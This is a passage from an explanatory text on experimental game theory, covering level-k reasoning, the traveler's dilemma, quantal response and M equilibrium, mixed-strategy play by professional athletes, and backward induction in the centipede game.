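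Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) found a larger gap in a new experiment. In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, they estimate that at least 60% of people stop reasoning because of something other than limited ability. They relied on choices alone, because asking people what they thought others were thinking might prompt deeper reasoning. They interpreted the choices cautiously, assuming that each person trusted others' rationality as much, and had thought about others' methods as little, as the choices allowed.

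Some of these changes in choice could be mistakes. To check, Friedenberg and Kneeland gave another group a game that differed only in the first player's payoffs. The first player's dominant choice stayed the same, so people who were sure that the first player was rational had no reason to choose differently. If the rest were only making mistakes, the two groups should have behaved alike. They didn't, so mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

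Friedenberg and Kneeland propose that people expect others to be rational with some probability and otherwise to follow a simple rule, such as choosing the option with the highest possible payoff, the highest guaranteed payoff or the highest total. This fits the choices of 88% of participants. Distrust also seems to have raised earnings, since people whose doubts held them back earned more on average than those without a gap.

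The 60% figure needs some care, because a player can notice that an opponent's choice depends on the opponent's payoffs without being able to work out the opponent's best reply to a third person. The experiment shows that most people could think further about others than their measured order suggests, but it doesn't show that they could have followed the whole argument to equilibrium.

*Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* tests whether players stop reasoning because they doubt others or because they have reached their own limit, and finds that limited ability matters more. Participants played some ring games in which everyone chose at the same time and others in which players moved in sequence. In the sequential games, a player needed one more step of reasoning to make the choice that matched her level in the simultaneous ones. Players who had held back because of doubts about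 others could take that step, unlike those who had already reached their limit. More than half of the level-2 and level-3 players failed to take it, and their scores on a separate test of cognitive ability supported this division between the two groups.

These results are less contradictory than they look. Friedenberg and Kneeland count a person as able to reason further if she reacts systematically to what others might do, whereas the sequential games require her to calculate another best reply. Many people may be able to do the first but not the second. The same person can also both doubt other players and have limited ability herself, and a player who finds the next step hard has some reason to suspect that others do too.

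### Changing the opponent and the stakes

If doubt about others holds people back, they should reason further against opponents they think reason well. In 2012, Marina Agranov and colleagues had students play the guessing game with a fraction of 2/3 against different kinds of opponent, including computers that chose at random and graduate students trained in game theory. Participants chose lower numbers when they thought they were facing the graduate students, so the limits of their own reasoning do not fully explain their usual guesses.

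Friedenberg and colleagues warn against concluding too much from such experiments. A person may try harder against a strong opponent, as a chess player might spend longer on each move. Her reasoning would then change with the opponent even if only the difficulty of the reasoning ever stopped her.

In a model that Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta published in 2016, each further step of reasoning takes mental effort, which depends on the player's ability, and brings a benefit, which depends on the payoffs. She stops when the next step would take more effort than it is worth. Suppose that three steps take 1, 3 and 9 units of effort. If each step is worth 5 units, she takes two, and if each is worth 10, she takes all three. This limits how far she can reason, but her choice also depends on how far she expects her opponent to reason. If she can take three steps but expects the opponent to take only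 one, she makes the choice that two steps lead to, because it is the best reply to what she expects the opponent to do.

Alaoui and Penta tested the model with a version of the 11–20 game in which two players who ask for the same amount also get a small bonus. The best reply to 11 is then 11, so the chain of best replies ends there instead of returning to 20. Players asked for less when the bonus for undercutting rose from 20 to 80. Students the experimenters had labelled as stronger also asked for less against each other than against those labelled as weaker.

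The standard level-k model can't explain the effect of the larger bonus, because asking for one less than the opponent is the best reply at either size. Players may reason more deeply when the bonus is larger, but a player who is unsure what the opponent will do may also ask for less without having thought any further. Leaving ties aside, a player who asks for 17 instead of 20 gives up 3 for a chance at the bonus. This is worthwhile if the chance is above 15% when the bonus is 20, or above about 4% when it is 80. The effect of the opponent's skill is stronger evidence that beliefs matter, because the payoffs were the same against both kinds of opponent.

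Most of these models assume that a player expects others to reason less far than she does. But a person who can reason no further may well suspect that her opponent can. *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2025) proposes a way to detect such players and tests it in an experiment. If they are common, people can make choices that no level predicts even though they have a sensible view of their opponents.

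### Does a person have a level?

If depth of reasoning depended mainly on ability, people who reason further than others in one game should tend to do so in another. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber tested this in 2015 with a family of games in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other and a family of two-person guessing games. They found no correlation between people's levels in the two families. Knowing which of two people had the higher level in one family did not help predict which would have the higher level in the other. People's levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other.

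The cost-benefit model allows for this, because the same step may be easy in one game and hard in another. But then a person's level in one game predicts little about her level in a new game unless we also know how hard she will find it. Beliefs about other players may vary too, since someone might trust strangers to see an obvious dominant choice in a small table but not to see why 0 wins a two-person guessing game. Some of the instability may also be measurement error. Cerigioni and colleagues found that a student's estimated order often differed between games, and a noisy measure lowers the correlation between games even if each person's ability is constant.

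Georganas, Healy and Weber also found that tests of ability mostly failed to predict people's levels, but Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, found that ability matters when they use people's stated beliefs as well as their choices. They had 394 students at Purdue University play 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. After every round, there was a 75% chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Before each game, the students picked one of ten strategies for the whole game, such as always defecting, or cooperating first and then copying the partner's last choice. In the first and last games, they also estimated how many people would choose each strategy.

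Players in this design choose a complete strategy for the repeated game at the start, which is like a single choice among ten options, so level-k reasoning applies. Level 1 plays the best reply to a random choice among the ten, and level 2 plays the best reply to level 1, but both may pick the same strategy. For example, when the gains from cooperation are small, always defecting is the best reply both to random play and to people who always defect, so Gill and Rosokha need players' stated beliefs to tell the two levels apart.

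Allowing for modest errors, 15% of students fitted only level 1 and 20% fitted only level 2 in the first game. Another 35% fitted both, and the rest fitted neither. By the last game, 8% were clearly level 1 and 33% were clearly level 2. Among students who were clearly one or the other, those who scored one standard deviation higher on an abstract reasoning test were 9 percentage points more likely to be level 2.

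Experience had a larger effect. The same students were 22 points more likely to be level 2 in the last game than in the first. They may have come to expect less random play simply because their partners in 24 games did not play at random, and not because they had learned to think more deeply. The falling numbers in Nagel's sessions had a similar explanation. Learning about partners is a less convincing explanation for the effect of ability, which Gill and Rosokha found to be about the same in the first game as in the last.

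## Payoff changes that equilibrium says should not matter

In a ring game, changing one player's payoffs should affect everyone who reasons far enough. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, mostly studied payoff changes that should leave some or all players' choices unchanged. They ran ten pairs of games with economics students at the University of Virginia, who played each game once. Most students played as equilibrium predicts in one game of each pair, which Goeree and Holt call the treasure, but the prediction failed badly in the other.

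### The traveler's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu invented this game in 1994. An airline loses the luggage of two travelers who had bought identical antiques, and asks each separately to claim compensation. In Goeree and Holt's version, claims are whole numbers of cents from 180 to 300. The airline pays both travelers the lower of the two claims, then moves an amount R from the one who claimed more to the one who claimed less. If R is 5 and the claims are 210 and 250, the travelers get 215 and 205.

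Claiming 300 is never a best reply when R is more than 1. If Row thinks Column might claim 299 or 300, she does better with 299. If he claims 300, it pays 299 + R rather than 300. If he claims 299, it avoids the penalty, and if he claims less, it pays the same as claiming 300. If she is sure he will claim less than 299, she should match the highest claim she thinks possible. This pays more than claiming 300 if he makes that claim, and the same if he goes lower.

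Column can work this out too, so neither expects a claim of 300. The same reasoning then rules out 299, then 298, and so on. After 120 rounds only 180 is left, so it is the only rationalizable claim and the only equilibrium. R must be more than 1 for this argument to work, but any such R gives the same result.

Goeree and Holt had 50 students play with R at 180 and again with R at 5, with other games in between.

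| | R = 180 | R = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium claim | 180 | 180 |
| Average claim | 201 | 280 |
| Most common claim | 180 (almost 80% of students) | 300 (a similar share) |

R does change how much a traveler loses by being wrong about the other. Suppose Row thinks Column will claim 300 with probability p and 180 otherwise, and she must choose between the same two claims. On average, claiming 300 earns her 120p − R more than claiming 180. When R is 5, 300 is therefore the better claim if p is above about 4%, but when R is 180 it is never better. So someone who slightly doubts that a stranger will follow 120 rounds of deletion has good reason to claim a lot when R is 5 and little when R is 180.

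Kindness is a poor explanation for this pattern. The airline pays twice the lower claim in total, whatever R is, so a student who wanted to maximize the pair's joint payoff would have claimed 300 in both versions.

Basu wrote in *The Traveler's Dilemma* (Scientific American) that he designed the game partly to contest economists' narrow view of rational behaviour. He blames the paradox on the assumption that rationality is common knowledge, and thinks that intuition is right here but is "awaiting validation by a better logic". Moro, Auday and Tohmé observe that even game theorists usually reject the equilibrium claim when they play each other. When Tilman Becker, Michael Carter and Jörg Naeve ran the game among members of the Game Theory Society, with claims from 2 to 100, only three of the 45 who named a single number chose the equilibrium claim of 2.

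### Matching pennies with one payoff changed

Goeree and Holt's other striking pair changes a single payoff in matching pennies. Row's payoff comes first, in cents.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | X, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In the ordinary game, X is 80. In the other two versions it is 320 and 44.

As in the 11–20 game, the mixed equilibrium must leave each player indifferent between the options. If Row plays Top with probability p, Left pays Column 40p + 80(1 − p) and Right pays him 80p + 40(1 − p). These are equal only when p is one half. X doesn't appear in either expression because only Row receives it, so in equilibrium Row plays Top half the time however large X is.

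Only Column's mix has to change. If he plays Left with probability q, Top pays Row Xq + 40(1 − q) and Bottom pays her 40q + 80(1 − q), which are equal when q = 40/X. Raising X makes Top more attractive to Row, so Column has to play Left less often to keep her indifferent.

| X | Top: equilibrium | Top: observed | Left: equilibrium | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
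| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

With 25 people in each role, 24 chose Top for a chance at $3.20 and only two chose it when the prize was 44 cents.

The Column players came close to equilibrium, but they didn't need equilibrium reasoning to get there. They only had to expect Row to go for the large payoff and respond by choosing Right, as a level-2 player does. Given how Row players actually chose, Right earned Column 78 cents on average and Left earned 42. Row players were also right to abandon the 50–50 mix, because with 16% of Column players choosing Left, Top paid about 85 cents and Bottom about 74.

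Weibull's objection that money may not measure what players value has some force here. Attitudes to risk can't explain Row's choices as an equilibrium, because Column can only get 40 or 80 cents, so he is indifferent between his two options only when Row plays Top half the time. But if Column were kind enough to value each cent of Row's a tenth as much as his own, he would be less keen to deny her $3.20, and the equilibrium share of Top would rise from 50% to 75%. When X is 44, however, the same kindness lowers the equilibrium share only from 50% to 48%, and the observed share was 8%.

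The other eight pairs of games range from coordination to auctions. In a team game where pay depends on the lowest effort, any common effort is an equilibrium at both effort costs, but people chose much lower efforts when the cost was high. In a sealed-bid auction, raising the possible values of the prize left the equilibrium bids unchanged, but people bid more. In other pairs, the prediction shifted a lot and behaviour changed much less than predicted. In two-stage bargaining, the first mover should have demanded far more when delay became costlier, but demands rose only part of the way. Goeree and Holt suspect that equilibrium works in some of the games "only by coincidence", as when the losses from erring in either direction happen to balance.

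### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, kept the assumption that players' expectations are correct but let players make mistakes. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The most common version, called logit, uses the formula from the noisy model of the 11–20 game. A player chooses option a with probability

P(a) = e^(λπ(a)) / Σ e^(λπ(b)),

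where π(a) is again the option's expected payoff, the sum runs over all the options b, and the precision λ is the inverse of the noise μ. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's expected payoffs are calculated from the other's true probabilities, mistakes included.

In matching pennies with X at 320 and λ at 0.05 for each cent of payoff, if Column plays Left 22% of the time, Top is worth 101.6 cents to Row and Bottom 71.2, a difference of 30.4. The formula then has her play Top with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.05 × 30.4)), which is 82%. If she does, Left is worth 25.6 cents less to Column than Right, and the formula has him play Left 22% of the time. Each probability leads to the other, so together they are a logit equilibrium.

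| λ | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 45% |
| 0.03 | 85% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 15% |
| no limit (Nash) | 50% | 12.5% |

In the logit model, Row responds to her own payoff, as people did. Because Column sometimes plays Left by mistake, the $3.20 payoff leads Row to play Top more often, until Column's avoidance of Left makes Top unattractive again. The model gets the direction of the departure from equilibrium right but understates its size. With the $3.20 payoff, it can't take Top above about 85% for any λ, and the observed share was 96%. With X at 44, it can't take Top below about 35%, and the observed share was 8%.

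Quantal response equilibrium also assumes that players' expectations are correct, which is hard to justify for strangers playing once. Goeree and Louis quote a behavioural economist who said, "I like the Q and the R but not the E." The equations above have no exact solution, so even a perfectly rational player would need a computer to approximate the answer, and would have to know λ for both players. A Nash equilibrium is far easier to check. Quantal response equilibrium therefore describes where error-prone players might settle, but doesn't explain how anyone could reason their way there.

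### Noise that grows with each layer of thought

Goeree and Holt proposed noisy introspection for games played once. In their model, noise increases with each further layer of reasoning, because it is harder to predict what someone thinks you think than what they will do. Goeree, Louis and Zhang later applied a version with the same amount of noise at every layer to the 11–20 game.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that noise is 20 cents for a player's own choice, which corresponds to λ = 0.05, and doubles with each layer. Row responds to what she expects Column to do, and she predicts his choice with noise of 40 cents. That prediction depends on what she thinks he expects her to do, with noise of 80 cents, and so on. After six or seven layers, the noise is so large relative to the payoffs that any assumption about deeper layers gives almost the same result, so the model needs no level-0 player.

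Working back up with X at 320, Row thinks Column expects her to play Top 81% of the time, so she expects him to play Left 35% of the time, and she plays Top 97% of the time. Column, reasoning the same way, expects her to play Top 93% of the time and plays Left 15% of the time. The predicted 97% and 15% are very close to the observed 96% and 16%. Column plays Left less than half as often as Row expects, and her error makes her play Top more often than the logit equilibrium allows.

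The same parameter values fit less well when X is 44. They predict 30% for Top and 61% for Left, but the observed shares were 8% and 80%. Less noise in the first layer and a steeper rise in noise across later layers would fit that game better. The freedom to choose these values to suit each game is the weak point of all such models.

### Can flexible errors fit anything?

In McKelvey and Palfrey's original account, a player adds a random error to the expected payoff of each option and picks the option with the highest total. The errors could be miscalculations, or features of the options that the theorist left out. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that if theorists may choose how the errors are distributed, the theory can match any behaviour in any single game. This holds even if they require the errors on different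 options to be independent, or require them all to have the same distribution, but not if they require both.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) illustrate this with a one-player example in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*. One option pays 1 and the other pays 2. Suppose the better option has no error, while the worse one has an error of +2 with probability 90% and −18 with probability 10%. The average error is zero for both, yet the player picks the worse option nine times out of ten. By changing the 90%, the theorist can make the player pick the worse option with any frequency.

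Goeree, Holt and Palfrey reply that nobody uses errors like these. Researchers almost always assume independent errors with the same distribution, as statisticians do in ordinary models of choice. The option with the higher expected payoff must then be the more likely choice, so cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can't exceed 50%. When two players prefer different matches, as the employer and the job applicant do, and each gets 6 from their preferred match and 2 from the other, each must give way between 25% and 50% of the time. In Russell Cooper's experiment without messages, players gave way 37% of the time.

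In response to an early draft of the criticism, they also defined a "regular" version of the theory directly in terms of behaviour. Its main conditions are that players choose better options more often than worse ones, and that improving an option makes players more likely to choose it. People sometimes violate these conditions. Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, give an example in which two players each choose Red, Blue or Yellow and earn the following payoffs.

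| | Opponent: Red | Opponent: Blue | Opponent: Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Blue | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Yellow | 80 | 100 | 40 |

Blue cannot be the most common choice in a regular quantal response equilibrium, where choices that pay more on average are more common. If Blue were the most common, Yellow would pay more on average than Red, so Yellow would be more common than Red. But then Yellow would also pay more than Blue and be more common than Blue, a contradiction. Yet 88% of people chose Blue. They expected only about half of the others to choose it and a quarter to choose Red, and Blue is the best reply to those expectations. The equilibrium fails here because it assumes that people's expectations are correct.

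So the theory is not empty if its users accept these restrictions. I think Haile and colleagues' narrower complaint still holds. They present their result as a warning about evidence and write that it implies "no critique of the QRE notion". A close fit in one game, with λ estimated from the same data, is weak evidence for the theory, particularly in small games where the restrictions rule out little. For example, a limit of 50% on cooperation is easy to satisfy. A better test is to hold the distribution of errors fixed and change the payoffs, which Goeree and Holt's pairs of games allow. The results of such tests are mixed. A single distribution of errors accounts for how claims vary with R in the traveler's dilemma, but other researchers have rejected a fixed distribution, and many re-estimate λ for each version of a game.

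### M equilibrium

Another response is to predict a region of behaviour instead of choosing an error distribution. Goeree and Louis (2021), in *M Equilibrium*, assume that players choose options more often when they expect them to pay more, and that these expectations, even if wrong, rank the options in the same order as the payoffs from the opponent's true behaviour. An M equilibrium is the largest set of choices and expectations that satisfy both assumptions.

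In matching pennies with X at 320, Top is better for Row if the chance of Left is above 12.5%, and Right is better for Column if the chance of Top is above 50%. If both hold, Row must play Top more than half the time and Column must play Left between 12.5% and 50% of the time. Every other ranking of the options leads to a contradiction. With X at 44, the same steps put Top below 50% and Left between 50% and 91%. Players chose Top 96% and Left 16% of the time with X at 320, and Top 8% and Left 80% of the time with X at 44, so both results lie inside their regions.

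M equilibrium's region for choices is essentially the set of all regular quantal response equilibria, so it shows exactly how much that theory allows. In a typical game where each player has up to three options, all the regions together cover at most a sixth of the possible behaviour.

Goeree and Louis tested it with five more versions of matching pennies. They started with one game and added constants to a player's payoffs, with each constant depending only on the opponent's choice. Like the bonus in the stag hunt, these constants don't change best replies or the predictions of Nash equilibrium, logit and level-k. Yet people's choices and stated expectations differed significantly between the five games. Their expectations were wrong in every game, and they played a best reply to those expectations about 65% of the time. The averages all fell within the M-equilibrium regions.

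This is a serious problem for the other theories and a modest success for M equilibrium. Its regions are identical for all five games, so the theory allows the differences but doesn't predict them. People played each game eight times with new partners and saw the results, so the averages don't reflect only first-time play. In one game of another pair that differed only by such constants, the average choice lay outside all four of the game's M equilibria. Goeree and Louis suggest that different people were playing different equilibria.

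Goeree himself now thinks the regions are too large. Goeree and García-Pola's replacement, S equilibrium, requires only that the same option be best given players' expectations and given the actual choices. An adjustable setting widens or narrows its prediction. Regions covering 5% of the possible choices contained 58% of the observed ones, which is a good rate for such small regions but still leaves out 42% of the data.

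### Repeating the game

Goeree and Holt's students had no chance to learn from these games. In an earlier experiment, Goeree, Holt, Monica Capra and Rosario Gomez had people play the traveler's dilemma repeatedly with changing partners. Players could claim from 80 to 200. These are the average claims in the last three rounds.

| R | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim | 195 | 186 | 119 | 138 | 85 | 81 |

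The equilibrium claim is 80 for every R. With a large R, claims ended up close to 80. With R at 5, the average claim started at about 180 and rose, so experience moved people toward the opposite end of the range. This counts against the idea that first-time play is just equilibrium play with mistakes that experience would remove. But the rise makes sense if people are learning, because when most others claim close to 200, claiming slightly less earns only a few cents more, and claiming 80 loses over a hundred cents.

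The same pattern persists in matching pennies. In 1995, Jack Ochs ran versions of the game with one payoff raised, and Row players kept choosing the option with the raised payoff well over half the time, even after dozens of rounds.

Barry O'Neill reported the best early result for equilibrium in 1987. He had 25 pairs each play a card game 105 times. Each player held four cards, and in equilibrium each should play the joker 40% of the time and the other three cards 20% each, which gives the first player a 40% chance of winning. First players won 41% of the time, and the average frequencies were near the predicted ones. But James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the data in 1990 and found that many individuals were far from the equilibrium mix, even though the averages were close to it. Players' choices also depended on earlier rounds, which an alert opponent could have exploited.

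### Professional players

Students who play for small sums for an hour may not be the right people to test. Professional tennis players and footballers regularly face games like matching pennies. In tennis, the server aims left or right and the receiver tries to guess which. In equilibrium, the server wins equally often on both sides, since otherwise she should aim more often at the better one.

Mark Walker and John Wooders tested this in 2001 with ten long tennis matches between top players, which gave 40 sets of serves. Differences in win rates between serves to the two sides were no more common than chance would produce. But servers switched sides more often than they would at random, a common error among people trying to look unpredictable.

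In 2003, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalty kicks from professional football. Kickers shoot better to one side, called their natural side. The table gives the percentage of kicks that scored.

| | Goalkeeper goes to kicker's natural side | Goalkeeper goes to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to natural side | 69.9 | 92.9 |
| Kick to other side | 95.0 | 58.3 |

If we treat these as payoffs, we can find the equilibrium with the method used for Column in matching pennies. The kicker must choose the natural side 61.5% of the time to make the goalkeeper indifferent, and the goalkeeper must go there 58.0% of the time to make the kicker indifferent. The actual figures were 60.0% and 57.7%. Individual players also scored or saved about equally often on either side, and their choices showed no pattern from one kick to the next. It is hard to think of a closer match between equilibrium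 and behaviour in any game in this literature.

Tests like these can miss departures from equilibrium if there are few observations per player, because small departures reduce a player's payoff only slightly. Larger data sets have given more mixed results. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and John Wooders examined almost half a million serves from over 3,000 matches. Win rates were very close to the theory for men and somewhat less close for women, and higher-ranked players were closer to it. Axel Anderson and colleagues also counted serves at the receiver's body and allowed for how one point affects the next. They rejected equilibrium and calculated that most elite servers could win more often by changing their mix of serves. Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt studied more than three million baseball pitches and found that pitchers threw too many fastballs and that their choices were partly predictable.

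Professionals have thousands of repetitions, quick feedback, records of their opponents and coaches who study those records, all of which one-shot players lack. Their success fits Nash's mass-action interpretation, but it would support the eductive one only if they could carry the skill to an unfamiliar game. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that Spanish professional footballers could. The footballers played O'Neill's card game and a game based on penalty kicks almost exactly as equilibrium predicts, while students did not. Wooders reanalysed the data and found that the footballers' mixes were less consistent with equilibrium than the averages suggested. When Levitt, John List and David Reiley gave similar games to professional poker players, bridge players and American professional soccer players, none of the groups played the equilibrium.

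## The centipede game: reasoning backwards from the end

A goalkeeper and a penalty kicker choose at the same moment. When players take turns, each can see what the other has done, and a simple way to look for an equilibrium is to start from the last move and work back. The centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, is the best-known test of this method because it leads to an answer that few people find sensible. Binmore named the game after a version with a hundred moves.

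### Working back from the last move

Ann and Bob take turns, starting with Ann. On each turn, a player can either take four fifths of the money, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles the total.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
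| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At move 4, Bob gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so he takes. Ann can work this out, so at move 3 she takes $1.60 rather than pass and get 80 cents when Bob takes. Bob expects this at move 2, so he takes 80 cents rather than pass and get 40. Ann expects that at move 1, so she takes 40 cents rather than pass and get 20. The game ends there, and the two of them get 50 cents in total instead of the $8 they would have got if both had passed at every move.

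This procedure is called backward induction. It produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best reply at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Adding more moves makes no difference, so Ann should also take at once in the hundred-move version.

Ann can do better by passing at move 1 even if she thinks Bob will probably take at move 2. Suppose she thinks he will pass with probability q, and she plans to take at move 3 if he does. Passing is then worth $0.20(1 − q) + $1.60q to her, which is more than the 40 cents she gets by taking if q is above 1/7. The threshold is the same for Bob at move 2 and for Ann at move 3, because all payoffs double with each pass.

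Backward induction also assumes more than the rationality of Bernheim's players. Suppose Ann and Bob each write down a complete plan before the game starts. If Bob is certain that Ann will take at once, he expects 10 cents whatever he plans, so even a plan to pass at move 4 is a best reply. If Ann expects him to follow that plan, her best reply is to pass all the way. Every plan is rationalizable in this sense, and deleting strictly dominated plans removes none of them. To arrive at the equilibrium, the players must also assume that everyone would choose well at moves they don't expect to reach.

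### What a pass would mean

That extra assumption creates a problem. Bob has a decision to make at move 2 only if Ann has passed at move 1. By backward induction, he should take, because Ann is rational and will take at move 3. But by the same reasoning, a rational Ann would have taken at move 1, and she passed.

Bob has to revise some belief, and the argument doesn't determine which. He might decide that Ann's hand slipped and that she will play properly from now on, as Selten assumed in his work on such games. He should then take, and backward induction still holds. Or he might decide that she is generous, or doesn't think ahead, or wants him to believe one of these things. If he now thinks there is more than a 1/7 chance that she will pass again, he should pass too.

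Ann can foresee this. If passing would make Bob doubt her rationality enough to pass too, she gets $1.60 at move 3 instead of 40 cents at move 1, so passing is rational. But if a rational Ann would pass, her pass gives Bob no reason to think she is irrational, and he should expect her to take at move 3.

Binmore raised the problem in 1987, and Philip Reny put it in terms of common belief in 1992. Even if the players commonly believe at the start that everyone maximises expected payoff, they can't still believe it after Ann passes, so play from then on need not follow backward induction. Bicchieri, in *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge*, found the same inconsistency and concluded that the players need less knowledge than theorists had assumed. In the four-move game, Bob needs only to be rational at move 4, Ann needs only to know at move 3 that he will be, and so on back to the start.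 Each player needs only limited knowledge about later moves, and nobody has to know that the others were rational at earlier ones.

### Aumann's theorem and its critics

Aumann nevertheless proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move, the backward-induction outcome follows. He required players to be rational at every move, including those that play never reaches, which theorists now call substantive rationality. The proof follows the steps above. Bob would take at move 4, Ann knows this and would take at move 3, and because rationality is common knowledge, the same reasoning applies at each earlier move.

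On this view, Bob has no contradiction to resolve, because if Ann passes, rationality was never common knowledge and the theorem doesn't apply. Aumann did not expect the result to persuade many people. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, quote his remark that most people would say "if this is rationality, they want none of it."

Binmore thought theorists had by then generally accepted his claim that rational players need not follow backward induction after someone departs from it. But he disputed that common knowledge could still guarantee that nobody would depart. The difficulty is that Ann takes at move 1 only because of what she expects to happen if she passes, so any explanation of why she takes must include how Bob would respond to a pass, even if she never makes one.

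In contrast to Aumann, Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply the backward-induction solution. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, showed that both proofs are correct but interpret "if Bob were to reach move 2, he would choose rationally" differently. Suppose Bob plans to pass at move 2. Aumann judges this plan by what Bob believes now. Bob is sure that Ann would take at move 3, so the plan is a mistake. Stalnaker judges it by what Bob would believe if he reached move 2, having seen Ann pass. He might then expect her to pass again, and the plan might be a good one.

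In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) later avoided this question for the first move by assuming common knowledge only that players choose rationally at the moves they actually reach. Suppose the longest game that this common knowledge allows ends when Ann takes at move 3. Then Bob passed at move 2 knowing that the game could last only one more move, and he gave up 80 cents for 40. That was irrational at a move he reached, so the longest possible game must be shorter. The same argument rules out every ending except a take at move 1.

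This works because what players know must be true. Players who are only certain about each other can be wrong, so they may behave differently. Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will take at once, but would pass if she surprised him. Ann is certain that he would react this way, so she passes. Both are rational, and each is certain at the start that the other is, yet the game continues. Elchanan Ben-Porath analysed this weaker assumption in 1997. In the four-move game, it allows play to reach move 3 but no further. Bob's pass at move 2 doesn't surprise Ann, so she is still certain that he would take at move 4, and she takes at move 3.

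Backward induction is sound if players have common knowledge of rationality in Aumann's sense. But strangers can at most be confident that the other player is rational, and the rules of the game don't determine what they should think when that confidence turns out to be misplaced.

### What people did

McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992) reported the first experiment, with students from Caltech and Pasadena City College. Players sat at networked computers, kept the same role throughout and met a new partner in each of up to ten rounds. The percentages below show where the four-move games, with the payoffs in the table above, ended. Each round had 29 games.

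| How the game ended | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | 28 | 48 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | 38 | 35 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | 24 | 3 |
| Nobody takes | 10 | 3 |

Nobody took immediately in the first round. The experiment also included a six-move game and a version with four times the stakes. Across the whole experiment, only one of the 138 participants took at every opportunity and nine passed at every opportunity, according to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in the Caltech magazine *Engineering & Science*.

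Passing was also profitable. Players in Ann's role earned about $1.52 on average in the first round, compared with the 40 cents they could have taken at the first move. Ten of the 29 first-round games went past move 3, which is further than even common certainty of rationality allows. Passing at move 3 was still the right choice, because Ann should pass there if Bob has more than a 1/7 chance of passing at move 4, and three of the ten players who reached move 4 passed.

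With experience, players moved towards the equilibrium but stopped well short of it. In the last round, just over half of the second players took at move 2. Taking at once is Ann's best reply only if she is more than 6/7 sure that the second player will do this, so passing at move 1 was still the better choice, worth about $1 on average. A 2015 replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, found that games unravelled towards the equilibrium somewhat faster than in the original experiment.

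### A few generous players

McKelvey and Palfrey's explanation was that some players are altruists who always pass, and that selfish players know this. They estimated that players expected about 5% of others to be altruists. Even though this is below the 1/7 threshold, selfish players can gain by imitating altruists.

Suppose 5% of players are altruists. If every selfish Bob took at move 2, Ann would know that anyone who passed was an altruist. She would then pass at move 3, and a selfish Bob would have done better to pass and take $3.20 at move 4. If every selfish Bob passed, Ann would learn nothing and take at move 3, so he would have done better to take at move 2. In equilibrium, just enough selfish Bobs pass to make Ann indifferent between taking and passing at move 3, which means that one in seven of the Bobs who pass is an altruist. The share of Bobs who pass at move 2 is then 7 × 5%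 = 35%. Ann does better by passing at move 1 if more than 1/7 of Bobs will pass at move 2, so even a selfish Ann passes. An altruist share of just over 2% would be enough to make her do so.

Players in this model revise their beliefs about an opponent who passes, which is the kind of revision the theorists disagree about. The revision is easy here because the players believed from the start that some people pass, so a pass doesn't surprise them.

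Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey then tested the altruism account with a game in which generosity gives no reason to pass. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, the total stays at $3.20, and each pass makes the split more uneven. If Ann takes at move 1, she and Bob get $1.60 each. If she passes and Bob takes, she gets $1.20 and he gets $2.00. If he passes too, she can take $2.30 at move 3. Selfish, generous and fair-minded players should all take immediately.

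In the first round of the six-move version, 28% of first movers took at once, and another 55% of games ended at move 2. A first mover gains on average by passing only if the second mover has more than a 36% chance of passing too, but only 5 of the 21 second movers who got to move (24%) passed. First movers who passed earned about $1.40 on average, 20 cents less than they would have earned by taking at once. Passing was usually a mistake here, and altruism can't explain it.

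Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey turned to quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes and allow for the mistakes of others. Applied separately to each move, the model fitted both kinds of game without assuming that any players were altruists. A player who passes early by mistake loses little, and the chance that an opponent will do so gives a careful player a reason to pass. Palfrey told the magazine that introspection is useful only up to a point.

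### Steps of reasoning over several moves

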